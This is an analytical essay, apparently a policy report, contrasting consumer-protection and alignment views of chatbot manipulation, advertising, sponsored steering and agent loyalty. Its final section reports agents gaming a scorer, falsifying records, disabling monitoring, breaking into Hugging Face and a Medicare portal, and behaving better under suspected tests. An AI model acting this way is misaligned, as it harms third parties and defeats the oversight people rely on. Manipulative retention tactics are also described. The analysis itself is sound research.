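| Asks "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

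People stayed in the conversation out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment or guilt kept them there. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75.4% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

These replies rank differently by technique than by effect. The plea offends people far more than the hint but holds them for less than half as long. People saw the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to quit the app, warn others or want the company sued. A company that removed only the replies its customers complain about would keep the hint, which holds people longest.

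People stayed about 26 seconds longer after the plea than after the neutral reply. If the same were true in ordinary use, a million such goodbyes would take up about 7,200 extra hours of users' time. The FTC may add up small losses like these when they affect many people. But the participants were paid and talked to the chatbot only once. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might feel guilty enough to stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

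### Dark patterns in model testing

Researchers have also applied the idea of dark patterns, which comes from website design, to tests of AI models. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts intended to provoke six patterns, including brand bias (favoring the developer's own products) and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarized or rephrased). The team came mainly from METR and Apart Research, which organizes AI safety research, so here safety researchers adopted a consumer-protection concept.

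Three AI judges found dark patterns in an average of 48% of conversations across 14 models, ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the relevant conversations, "user retention" in 77% and sycophancy in 13%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The benchmark measures only technique. It uses "user retention" to mean attempts to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The test involved no real users, so it did not measure whether these attempts kept anyone using the chatbot. Because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behavior, the 48% figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues nevertheless write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", a claim about intent that a model's answers cannot establish. A model may praise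 its maker because someone trained it to, or because its training text contained a lot of such praise.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative techniques change what people think and do. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either read a set of cards or talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. Both the cards and the model argued for one side. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use techniques such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They gave another version the same hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and decided whether to act on them, for example by donating part of their pay.

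In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. The extra manipulation usually had no detectable effect on the outcome.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model beat the cards on three of four measures; neither beat the other |
| Investment | Both versions beat the cards on three measures; the manipulative version beat the other on one |
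| Supplements | The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences; the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones |

Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning outsiders correlated with more. The link may not be causal, since the model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting. Still, the pleading message in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment also relied on guilt and was the least effective of the five. Counting manipulative phrases is evidently a poor way to predict how many people a chatbot will sway, at least on the subjects Akbulut and colleagues tested, which did not include companionship or romance.

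### Whether users notice

Customers can put market pressure on manipulative companies only if they recognize the manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, unwanted sexual role-play, commercial bias and intrusions on privacy. They often missed flattery and politeness, or took them for ordinary chatbot behavior. A smaller group recognized some of the tactics but accepted them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

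The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, and participants could compare the two replies side by side, which probably made the tactics easier to spot. People in a live conversation noticed much less. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. They could flag anything manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted patterns.

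Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them toward. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, although people who saw them did not flag manipulation significantly more often. Making people write a response to each warning gave no clear additional benefit. No group received non-manipulative advice, so the experiment cannot show how many recommendations people would have followed anyway.

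These findings help a consumer advocate meet the second part of the FTC's unfairness test, because people cannot reasonably avoid an influence they do not notice. They also suggest that complaint counts understate manipulation, because people are unlikely to report an influence they did not notice.

### Why intent is awkward for both sides

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so most of them gain when people stay. But a chatbot's plea for the user to stay can have several causes. A developer may have asked for it in the system prompt. Preference training may have rewarded replies that kept people typing. The model may be imitating romantic fiction, in which lovers often beg each other not to go, or a user may have written a clingy character. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains their findings, and whether the apps' designers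 know how often such pleas occur.

A company can also profit from a manipulative tactic that nobody there designed. Suppose it tests two versions of its model and releases the one with longer sessions, without reading how the conversations end. If the sessions were longer because the model pleaded with users to stay, the company has selected for manipulation by accident. Under a strict intent test, it would escape responsibility and have a good reason never to read the conversations.

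Alignment researchers have difficulty attributing intent to a model. Akbulut and colleagues could refer to a "covert goal" because they had written it into the model's instructions, so the intention was theirs. When a companion app's model pleads without such instructions, its words could reflect either a learned goal of prolonging conversations or mere imitation. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining dark patterns in chatbots as manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent".

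It is easier to prove what a company knew than what it intended. PolyBuzz's developer may not have planned the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, but a company that reads such an audit and leaves the replies in place has chosen to keep them. Records of its internal trials could show whether it knew about them earlier.

### Emotional dependence

Dependence on a companion chatbot can develop over months without any manipulative message, simply because the chatbot is kind and always available. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of real conversations with companions, describes users who disclose a problem, receive support and return for more. Emotional dependence appeared alongside harm to relationships 25 times, the third-highest count of any theme. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". These counts do not show whether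 the dependence or the isolation came first.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI over time. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. The odds that someone kept using the chatbot nearly doubled for each one-point rise in how intensively they used it at the start, but how much they initially used it for companionship did not significantly predict whether they continued. Following people over time gives stronger evidence than surveying them once, but these users chose for themselves to use the chatbot, and someone whose friendships are already fading may both turn to a companion and become unhappier.

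Earlier experiments by De Freitas and others, however, found that companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, add that companions often complement human relationships and that users typically know they are not talking to a person. They treat the suicides that followed intense chatbot use as warnings of the ways serious harm could occur, but caution that these cases do not establish that companions generally cause such outcomes.

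Researchers also lack a good measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that current scales do not match young adults' own accounts of whether they depend on AI. Two studies of the same users could therefore reach different conclusions only because they used different questionnaires.

Attachment gives the company power over the customer, whatever its effect on well-being. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user compared a model update to "an unwanted breakup". Another could have recreated the character on a different service but did not expect it to feel like the same companion. Kennedy's right to choose depends on a dissatisfied customer being able to go elsewhere. A user who would lose a friend by switching is in a weak position when the subscription price goes up. A test based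 on technique would miss this problem if the chatbot had never pleaded with the user to stay.

### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies' frameworks for severe risks treat persuasion as a capability that could become dangerous. The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would instead handle the risk through its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

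One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a biological weapon, for example.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it involving human participants. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold and still labels it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this would reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale.

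In May, OpenAI (2026) partly reversed itself by including harmful manipulation among the four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. But it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk levels for it, though it does for the other three. It still believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not track persuasion. The company described that framework in May as the foundation of its approach and was revising it by August.

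The DeepMind study used methods that Google had applied to Gemini 3 Pro, which is evidence in the dispute over testing that a company can test for manipulation around the time of a release. Such testing takes a lot of work, though, because results on one subject did not predict results on another, and Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

A companion chatbot that pleads with users to keep chatting is outside the main concern of both Google's and OpenAI's frameworks. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors", and OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. A company whose chatbot pressures its own customers is unlikely to count as a threat actor in this sense. A few extra minutes of chat are also not harm on a severe scale, so in practice these users depend on consumer law for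 protection.

### Whether an effect test condemns ordinary persuasion

The main objection to defining manipulation by its effect is that all successful persuasion changes what people believe or do, including a doctor talking a patient out of smoking. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the facts a chatbot supplied were among the main reasons it persuaded people about politics. If effect were the only test, the most informative chatbot might count as the most manipulative. They call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot distinguish a participant who gave in to guilt from one who was convinced by a good argument.

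One reply is to count only effects that leave the person worse off. This clears the doctor, but also someone who tricks a patient into taking a useful medicine, which many people would still call manipulation. A better reply is to ask whether people would accept the influence if they understood how it worked. The former smoker probably would, whereas someone who stayed to hear "one more thing" that turned out to be nothing probably would not. But Shi and colleagues' participants disagreed about which tactics were acceptable, and a regulator can hardly ban a sentence for some users and allow it for others.

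European law has a more practical answer, which is to require that a practice impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Giving someone accurate facts does not do that. But the regulator must then look at how the influence worked, so the effect test depends partly on technique.

A definition of manipulation based on technique can also cover ordinary behavior. When a host says "You're leaving already?" to a departing guest, nobody considers it manipulation. The host is presumably sorry to see the guest go and does not earn more if the guest stays. A list of forbidden phrases cannot account for sincerity or profit, but a rule against false claims of feeling or need by businesses that profit from them comes closer.

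### Evidence that could decide between the tests

The most useful study would take place inside a real companion app. Since several apps already send manipulative messages when users say goodbye, researchers could turn these messages off for a random half of consenting users and follow both groups for six months. They should record spending, sleep and time with other people as well as time in the app. At the end, they could show users some of their own conversations and ask whether they were glad they had stayed.

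If users who received pleas were worse off only when they stayed, the effect test would capture most of what matters, and regulators could ignore pleas that fail. If even those who left promptly felt more anxious or guilty afterward, the case for banning the technique itself would be stronger. If neither group was worse off, the case against pleading would depend on the principle that a business should not pressure people by lying to them, which no trial can prove or disprove.

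Evidence of intent would have to come from companies' prompts, training records and internal trials. This evidence would help a court decide how severely to punish a company. Intent matters less to the definition of harm, because the user reads the same plea whether a designer wrote it or training produced it.

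## Privacy, pricing and advertising: concerns alignment research rarely studies

Companies deliberately sell advertisements, reuse chat records and charge shoppers different prices, and their software usually carries out these decisions correctly. By contrast, a companion chatbot may plead with users to stay without anyone at the company having planned it. The deliberate practices are among consumer organizations' main complaints. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist of demands from March 2026, devotes three of its seven headings to personalization, pricing and AI systems that make contracts. Alignment researchers have written less about these practices, probably because a system that does what its operator wants doesn't have the kind of fault they look for.

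### Chat records

People often tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A company that stores these conversations can use them to train models, tailor answers or choose advertisements, and the advertising use gives it a reason to encourage people to disclose more. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, cites research in which empathetic replies made people trust a chatbot more and disclose more to it. A company funded by advertising can therefore profit from an empathetic chatbot through better-targeted ads as well as longer sessions.

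ChatGPT has carried ads since early 2026. In the first test, OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the default was narrower by late August. If someone asks for help choosing a mattress, ChatGPT selects an ad based on the current topic, the user's rough location and the type of device. It uses wider activity only if the user opts in to personalized ads. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but no conversations.

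The remaining objection is to how the company itself uses the records. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads across its other services. BEUC wants personalization switched off by default and asks legislators to consider banning all advertising based on tracking or profiling. OpenAI's opt-in is consistent with the first demand but not the second.

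AI agents can read much more than chats. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that an agent with access to several services can infer financial distress, cognitive decline or immigration status, even if the user never mentioned them.

### Personalized prices

Suppose one shopper would pay up to $4 for a dozen eggs and another up to $5. A store with a single price will usually charge both $4. If it can tell the two apart, it can charge the second shopper $5 and collect a dollar she would otherwise have kept. Browsing histories and chat records help sellers tell such shoppers apart.

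In the best-known recent investigation, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups recruited 437 volunteers in September 2025 to put the same items from the same store into their online carts at the same time on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that, in tests in four cities, 74% of items appeared at more than one price. Shoppers at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., saw five prices for the same eggs, starting at $3.99. ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers* reports that the cost of a whole basket varied by an average of 7%, with an estimated cost to a typical family of up to $1,200 a year.

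Instacart told Fortune (2025) that it had assigned the prices at random and had not used personal information. If so, the investigation documented hidden price differences but not personalized prices. The $1,200 estimate then looks like a worst case, since a family that gets random prices will overpay for some items and save on others. But random tests still show how demand changes with price, which is useful to a retailer that wants to personalize prices later. Instacart stopped the tests in December 2025, after the investigation became public.

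BEUC would ban prices based on tracking or profiling, except discounts. A seller could get around the ban by raising its list price and giving a "discount" to everyone except the people it expects to pay the full price.

### Advertising inside assistants

By October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT, and its ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Other companies have made different choices about advertising, and Qiu and Mei compiled what each had said publicly by May.

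| Product | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; chats may personalize ads elsewhere |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the app; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
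| Claude | No ads |

A labeled ad beside an answer is the easiest kind to regulate. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence, each harder to observe than the one before: naming a product, framing a subject favorably, steering what the user does next, and shaping what the user wants over time. They define influence as the difference that a commercial intervention makes:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it),

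for the same user and the same context. If an assistant recommends a certain mattress in 10% of answers when nobody has paid, and in 25% after the maker pays, the influence is 15 percentage points. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which amounts to a claim that this difference is zero for the text of the answer. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim because they have no version of ChatGPT without the advertising business to compare it with.

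OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ad revenue at $1 billion a year and weekly users at more than a billion. Free access benefits people who can't afford a subscription. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm from ads depends on what the ads lead them to buy.

### A shopping agent that earns a commission

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for wireless headphones with certain features. Two pairs, A and B, qualify and are equally good. The seller of pair B pays the agent's operator a 10% commission.

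| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $140 |
| Commission to the operator | $0 | $14 |

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models such a choice using a weighted sum of the buyer's and the operator's interests. Without the paper's adjustment for the buyer's wealth, pair A scores −100b and pair B scores −140b + 14g, where b is the weight on the buyer's money and g is the weight on the operator's. The agent therefore chooses B if 14g is greater than 40b, which means that a dollar for the operator counts for more than about $2.86 of the buyer's money.

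If the operator sets the weights that way, the agent buys pair B and the buyer loses $40, of which $14 goes to the operator and $26 to the seller. The agent has found a suitable product, completed the purchase and followed its instructions exactly, so it would get full marks on a test of obedience to the operator. The buyer, who may never learn that pair A existed, would have been $26 better off paying the operator a $14 fee for an honest choice.

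Across a million such purchases, buyers would lose $40 million. The FTC could treat this as unfair if the agent never showed buyers the cheaper pair.

### How models respond to sponsors

Wu and colleagues tested this conflict on 23 models acting as travel assistants. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the model to favor certain airlines. The model chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Newer models have since replaced these.

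When users instead asked for a particular unsponsored airline, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. They did not misstate its features, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. This omission could count as deception under US law.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to poorer ones (48.6%). In the replication in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700, a gap of about $750. If users always took the advice, richer ones would overpay by an average of about $116 more per trip than poorer ones. The effect resembles personalized pricing, although no airline changed a fare.

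Maier and colleagues also found a simple defense. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models. But people have to know to ask, and a table of lenders would not help someone who shouldn't borrow at all. Two OpenAI models told to promote payday lenders did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial distress.

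The experiment's prompts left the models a choice, and they chose very differently. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests. *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models merely followed instructions, which is good from a safety perspective, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best. The article is right that the experiment does not show any company steering its customers. But GPT-5.1 failed to follow the instruction to consider only the customer's interests, which should worry the operator as well as the customer.

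An agent can cost its user money even when no sponsor is involved. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, and the models' average price per night ranged from $247 to $393. Some of the extra money bought better hotels, so the $146 difference is not all loss, but few travelers would guess that the choice of model affects the price this much.

Paid placements in the tools that agents use appear to be rare so far. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 public servers that supply agents with tools such as product searches, and found evidence of advertising on 0.57%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not examine servers that require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected carried a "sponsored" label. Buyers may not see even those labels, because the ad goes to the model first and the model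 may omit the label from its answer.

### Aligned with whom

The headphone agent is aligned with its operator but misaligned with its user, as is a companion chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking. Calling the agent "aligned" without saying with whom is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust it.

Some alignment researchers have made the same point. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, proposes treating alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favoring one of them at another's expense, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. It can also favor the user at society's expense. If the headphone buyer asked the agent to write fake reviews in return for a refund, an obedient agent would cheat other shoppers.

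*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls the commission case the "agentic loyalty problem". A human agent who knew an item was available for $425 but bought it for $450 because of a deal with the seller would breach a legal duty to the client. Software owes no such duty, and the company behind it may not owe one either.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose this duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. They propose four obligations:

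1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

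The second obligation matters most in the headphone case. If the operator only had to disclose, it could admit to a commission on pair B and still hide pair A. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would also forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers take on fiduciary duties when they design an assistant to seem to act for the user and the user comes to rely on it. On this view, a company that secretly exploits a client's data breaches its duty and wrongs the client, even if the client loses nothing. The FTC's unfairness test, by contrast, requires that a practice cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

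Consumer Reports is trying to make AI agents' loyalty measurable through Loyal Agents, a project it runs with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The project plans an open rating service and tests of agents' loyalty in simulated settings, according to the lab's *Loyal Agents*. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI attended its second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. A separate Consumer Reports standard for AI in consumer finance requires products to make the customer's financial interests their primary objective.

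These tests will face the proxy problem. Loyal Agents plans to use a language model as the judge, and a company that trains its agent to score well with the judge may get an agent that only sounds loyal. The testers must also decide what loyalty requires when one traveler wants the $247 room and another would gladly pay $393.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes avoiding the conflict by using agents that have no obligations to a platform and could run on the user's own hardware. Such agents would remove the operator's commission, but someone would still have to pay for them.

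### How far alignment research neglects these harms

According to Lange, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling wrote in 2025 that standard framings of alignment have tended to leave out systems that advance the developer's interests at users' expense. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* also treats whom an agent serves as a separate question from alignment.

Alignment researchers are, however, starting to give advertising and steering more attention. Wu and colleagues present their experiment as a test of models trained to align with users' preferences. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examines misalignment in models trained to win customers and audiences, and reports that training on simulated shoppers also made the models' product descriptions more persuasive to real people. Kran and colleagues' DarkBench also covers brand bias. But *TourMart* (2026), which offers a method for auditing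 travel agents, argues that ordinary safety scores cannot detect whether a model favors suppliers who pay more.

All of this work concerns what a model says or recommends. It does not examine how retailers set prices for individual shoppers or what companies do with conversations after they end. The claim that alignment research neglects consumer concerns is strongest for those two practices.

### Whether these harms need law more than research

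Alignment researchers have little to add on prices and chat records, because those harms come largely from business decisions. Publicity ended Instacart's price tests, and more accurate pricing software might have cost shoppers more.

Companies may object that loyalty is too complex to guarantee in systems they do not fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that this would be a reason not to deploy the agents, rather than a reason not to regulate them.

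Enforcing a law against steering requires evidence, but buyers rarely see the options they were steered away from. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would suffice, since each loss is small and hidden. Technical audits can supply some of the evidence. *TourMart*, for example, compares how often a simulated traveler accepts the same offer after two different messages. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag that would let an app identify an item as a paid placement, regardless of what the model writes.

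Research is also needed when the operator wants to be loyal. A shopping agent that earns no commissions can still pass on an unlabeled ad from an outside search tool, and a legal duty alone will not enable the agent to recognize one.

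## Agents that act without permission: concerns consumer groups rarely raise

Alignment researchers worry more about agents that go beyond the job their user gave them than about a shopping agent that passes on a hidden advertisement while doing its job. An agent that goes beyond its job might enter systems without permission, mislead the people or programs that check its work, or behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Until recently, most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments, but in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into computers belonging to another company and to a government.

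### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed environment, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the environment. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

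Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of an unnoticed fault in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar cheating when they made programming tasks impossible on purpose. Within hours the agents could produce passing answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and do not seem to have had anything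 against the company. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get past.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This makes the incident harder to blame on unclear instructions than some cheating that nearly vanished in Zhong and colleagues' experiments when the instructions improved.

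The agents also tried to hide their cheating. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, although every case they saw was a small trial. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, adds that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies increasingly rely on software to watch their agents. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

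The investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved, with some limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact confidential information, though the investigators state that they noted anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading. More importantly for anyone with data on Hugging Face, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach, so customers cannot learn from the report whether the agents saw their files.

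### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident came to light only in September. OpenAI's research team had asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one health body. On 19 June it broke into another body's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

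OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, called the situation "unacceptable", and criticized the delay and how OpenAI had reported the breach, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

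OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. Albanese also knew of no evidence that personal information had been accessed, though investigations were continuing.

This incident is a data-security problem on EPIC's lists, and the Norwegian Consumer Council would put it under security and fraud. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme it is a malfunction, because the system went outside its intended limits and nobody meant it to. These classifications lead to different questions about what happened that night.

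| | A data breach affecting the public | Unauthorized action by a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An outsider took non-public files from a government health portal | An agent with a research task broke into a system to finish it |
| Known damage | Investigation and repair costs; possible loss of public trust; no known loss of patient data | People lost control of the agent, whatever the files contained |
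| What to ask next | What did the outsider take, who should have been told sooner, and who pays? | Why did training produce this behavior, and would the agent go further? |
| What it leaves out | The agent may do the same thing to someone else | The government waited 83 days for a warning and had to clean up |

If the portal had held patient records, the breach would have been a serious privacy harm to identifiable people, who would have had a strong claim to compensation. Alignment researchers would still describe the incident in almost the same way. The agent had already tried to get non-public medical data elsewhere, so the outcome was probably mild more because of what the portal contained than because the agent held back.

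If a human thief had taken the same files, the breach would have been much the same for Medicare, but alignment researchers would have had nothing to investigate. Repairing the portal would keep out both the thief and the agent without changing the agent's tendency to break into other portals. Retraining the agent would correct that tendency, but it would leave the portal open to thieves and would not require OpenAI to report the next breach any sooner.

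### Models that suspect a test

If OpenAI retrained such an agent, the company would need to test whether the retraining had worked, and the agent might recognize the test. The agent might behave the same way regardless, but if it behaves better because it suspects a test, a good result is much weaker evidence that the retraining worked.

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests. Researchers could normally be confident that its rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and the suspicion always made it behave well, only the other 40 would show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. From those 40, researchers could be confident only that its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't suspect a test is below about 7%.

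The Hugging Face incident is a reason to take the problem seriously. Those agents planned for days around what they wrongly believed the scorer would check. An agent that adjusts its behavior because it thinks it is being evaluated may behave differently when it doesn't.

Consumer organizations have already seen other products behave differently under testing. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Germany's federation of consumer organizations sued on behalf of owners and reached a settlement in 2020. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests in ordinary shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially good samples, but this precaution fails if the product itself can recognize the tester.

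The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, while a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to. Still, a parent relying on a chatbot's safety rating, like the buyer of a diesel car, has an interest in how the product behaves outside the test. Consumer testers would be unwise to assume that a model cannot distinguish a researcher posing as a teenager for a few minutes from an ordinary user, even if the researcher may look more like one than a laboratory test does.

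### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Other states had already sued the company over ChatGPT's conversations with users, but the California case concerns agents in a laboratory test. Bonta's two claims rest on laws that do not mention AI.

One claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance. In California, this means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right that affects a community or a considerable number of people at once. The state doesn't have to show that each of them suffered equally. In 2017, a California appeals court extended the idea to products when it held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous.

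The other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading users and the public about its testing. An attorney general bringing such a claim must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the agents' behavior as a legal injury caused by OpenAI's choices. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. A court could ask what OpenAI knew, what precautions it took and what it told the public, without having to determine the agents' goals.

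The injury in the nuisance claim is the danger to everyone who relies on a connected computer. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point in 2016 when they described side effects as harm to outsiders, but they were proposing research problems rather than seeking a court order, as Bonta is.

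The deception claim may be easier to prove. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. "Constant oversight" is a vaguer claim than a therapist's license number, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

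Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI warned dozens of other organizations that agents had entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, according to the state. The access to personal data may be the most important allegation in the case for a consumer organization, because it involves identifiable people losing some privacy, whether or not they ever used ChatGPT. The complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this refers to the Medicare portal, the claim is stronger than the Australian account, in which the portal held non-sensitive information.

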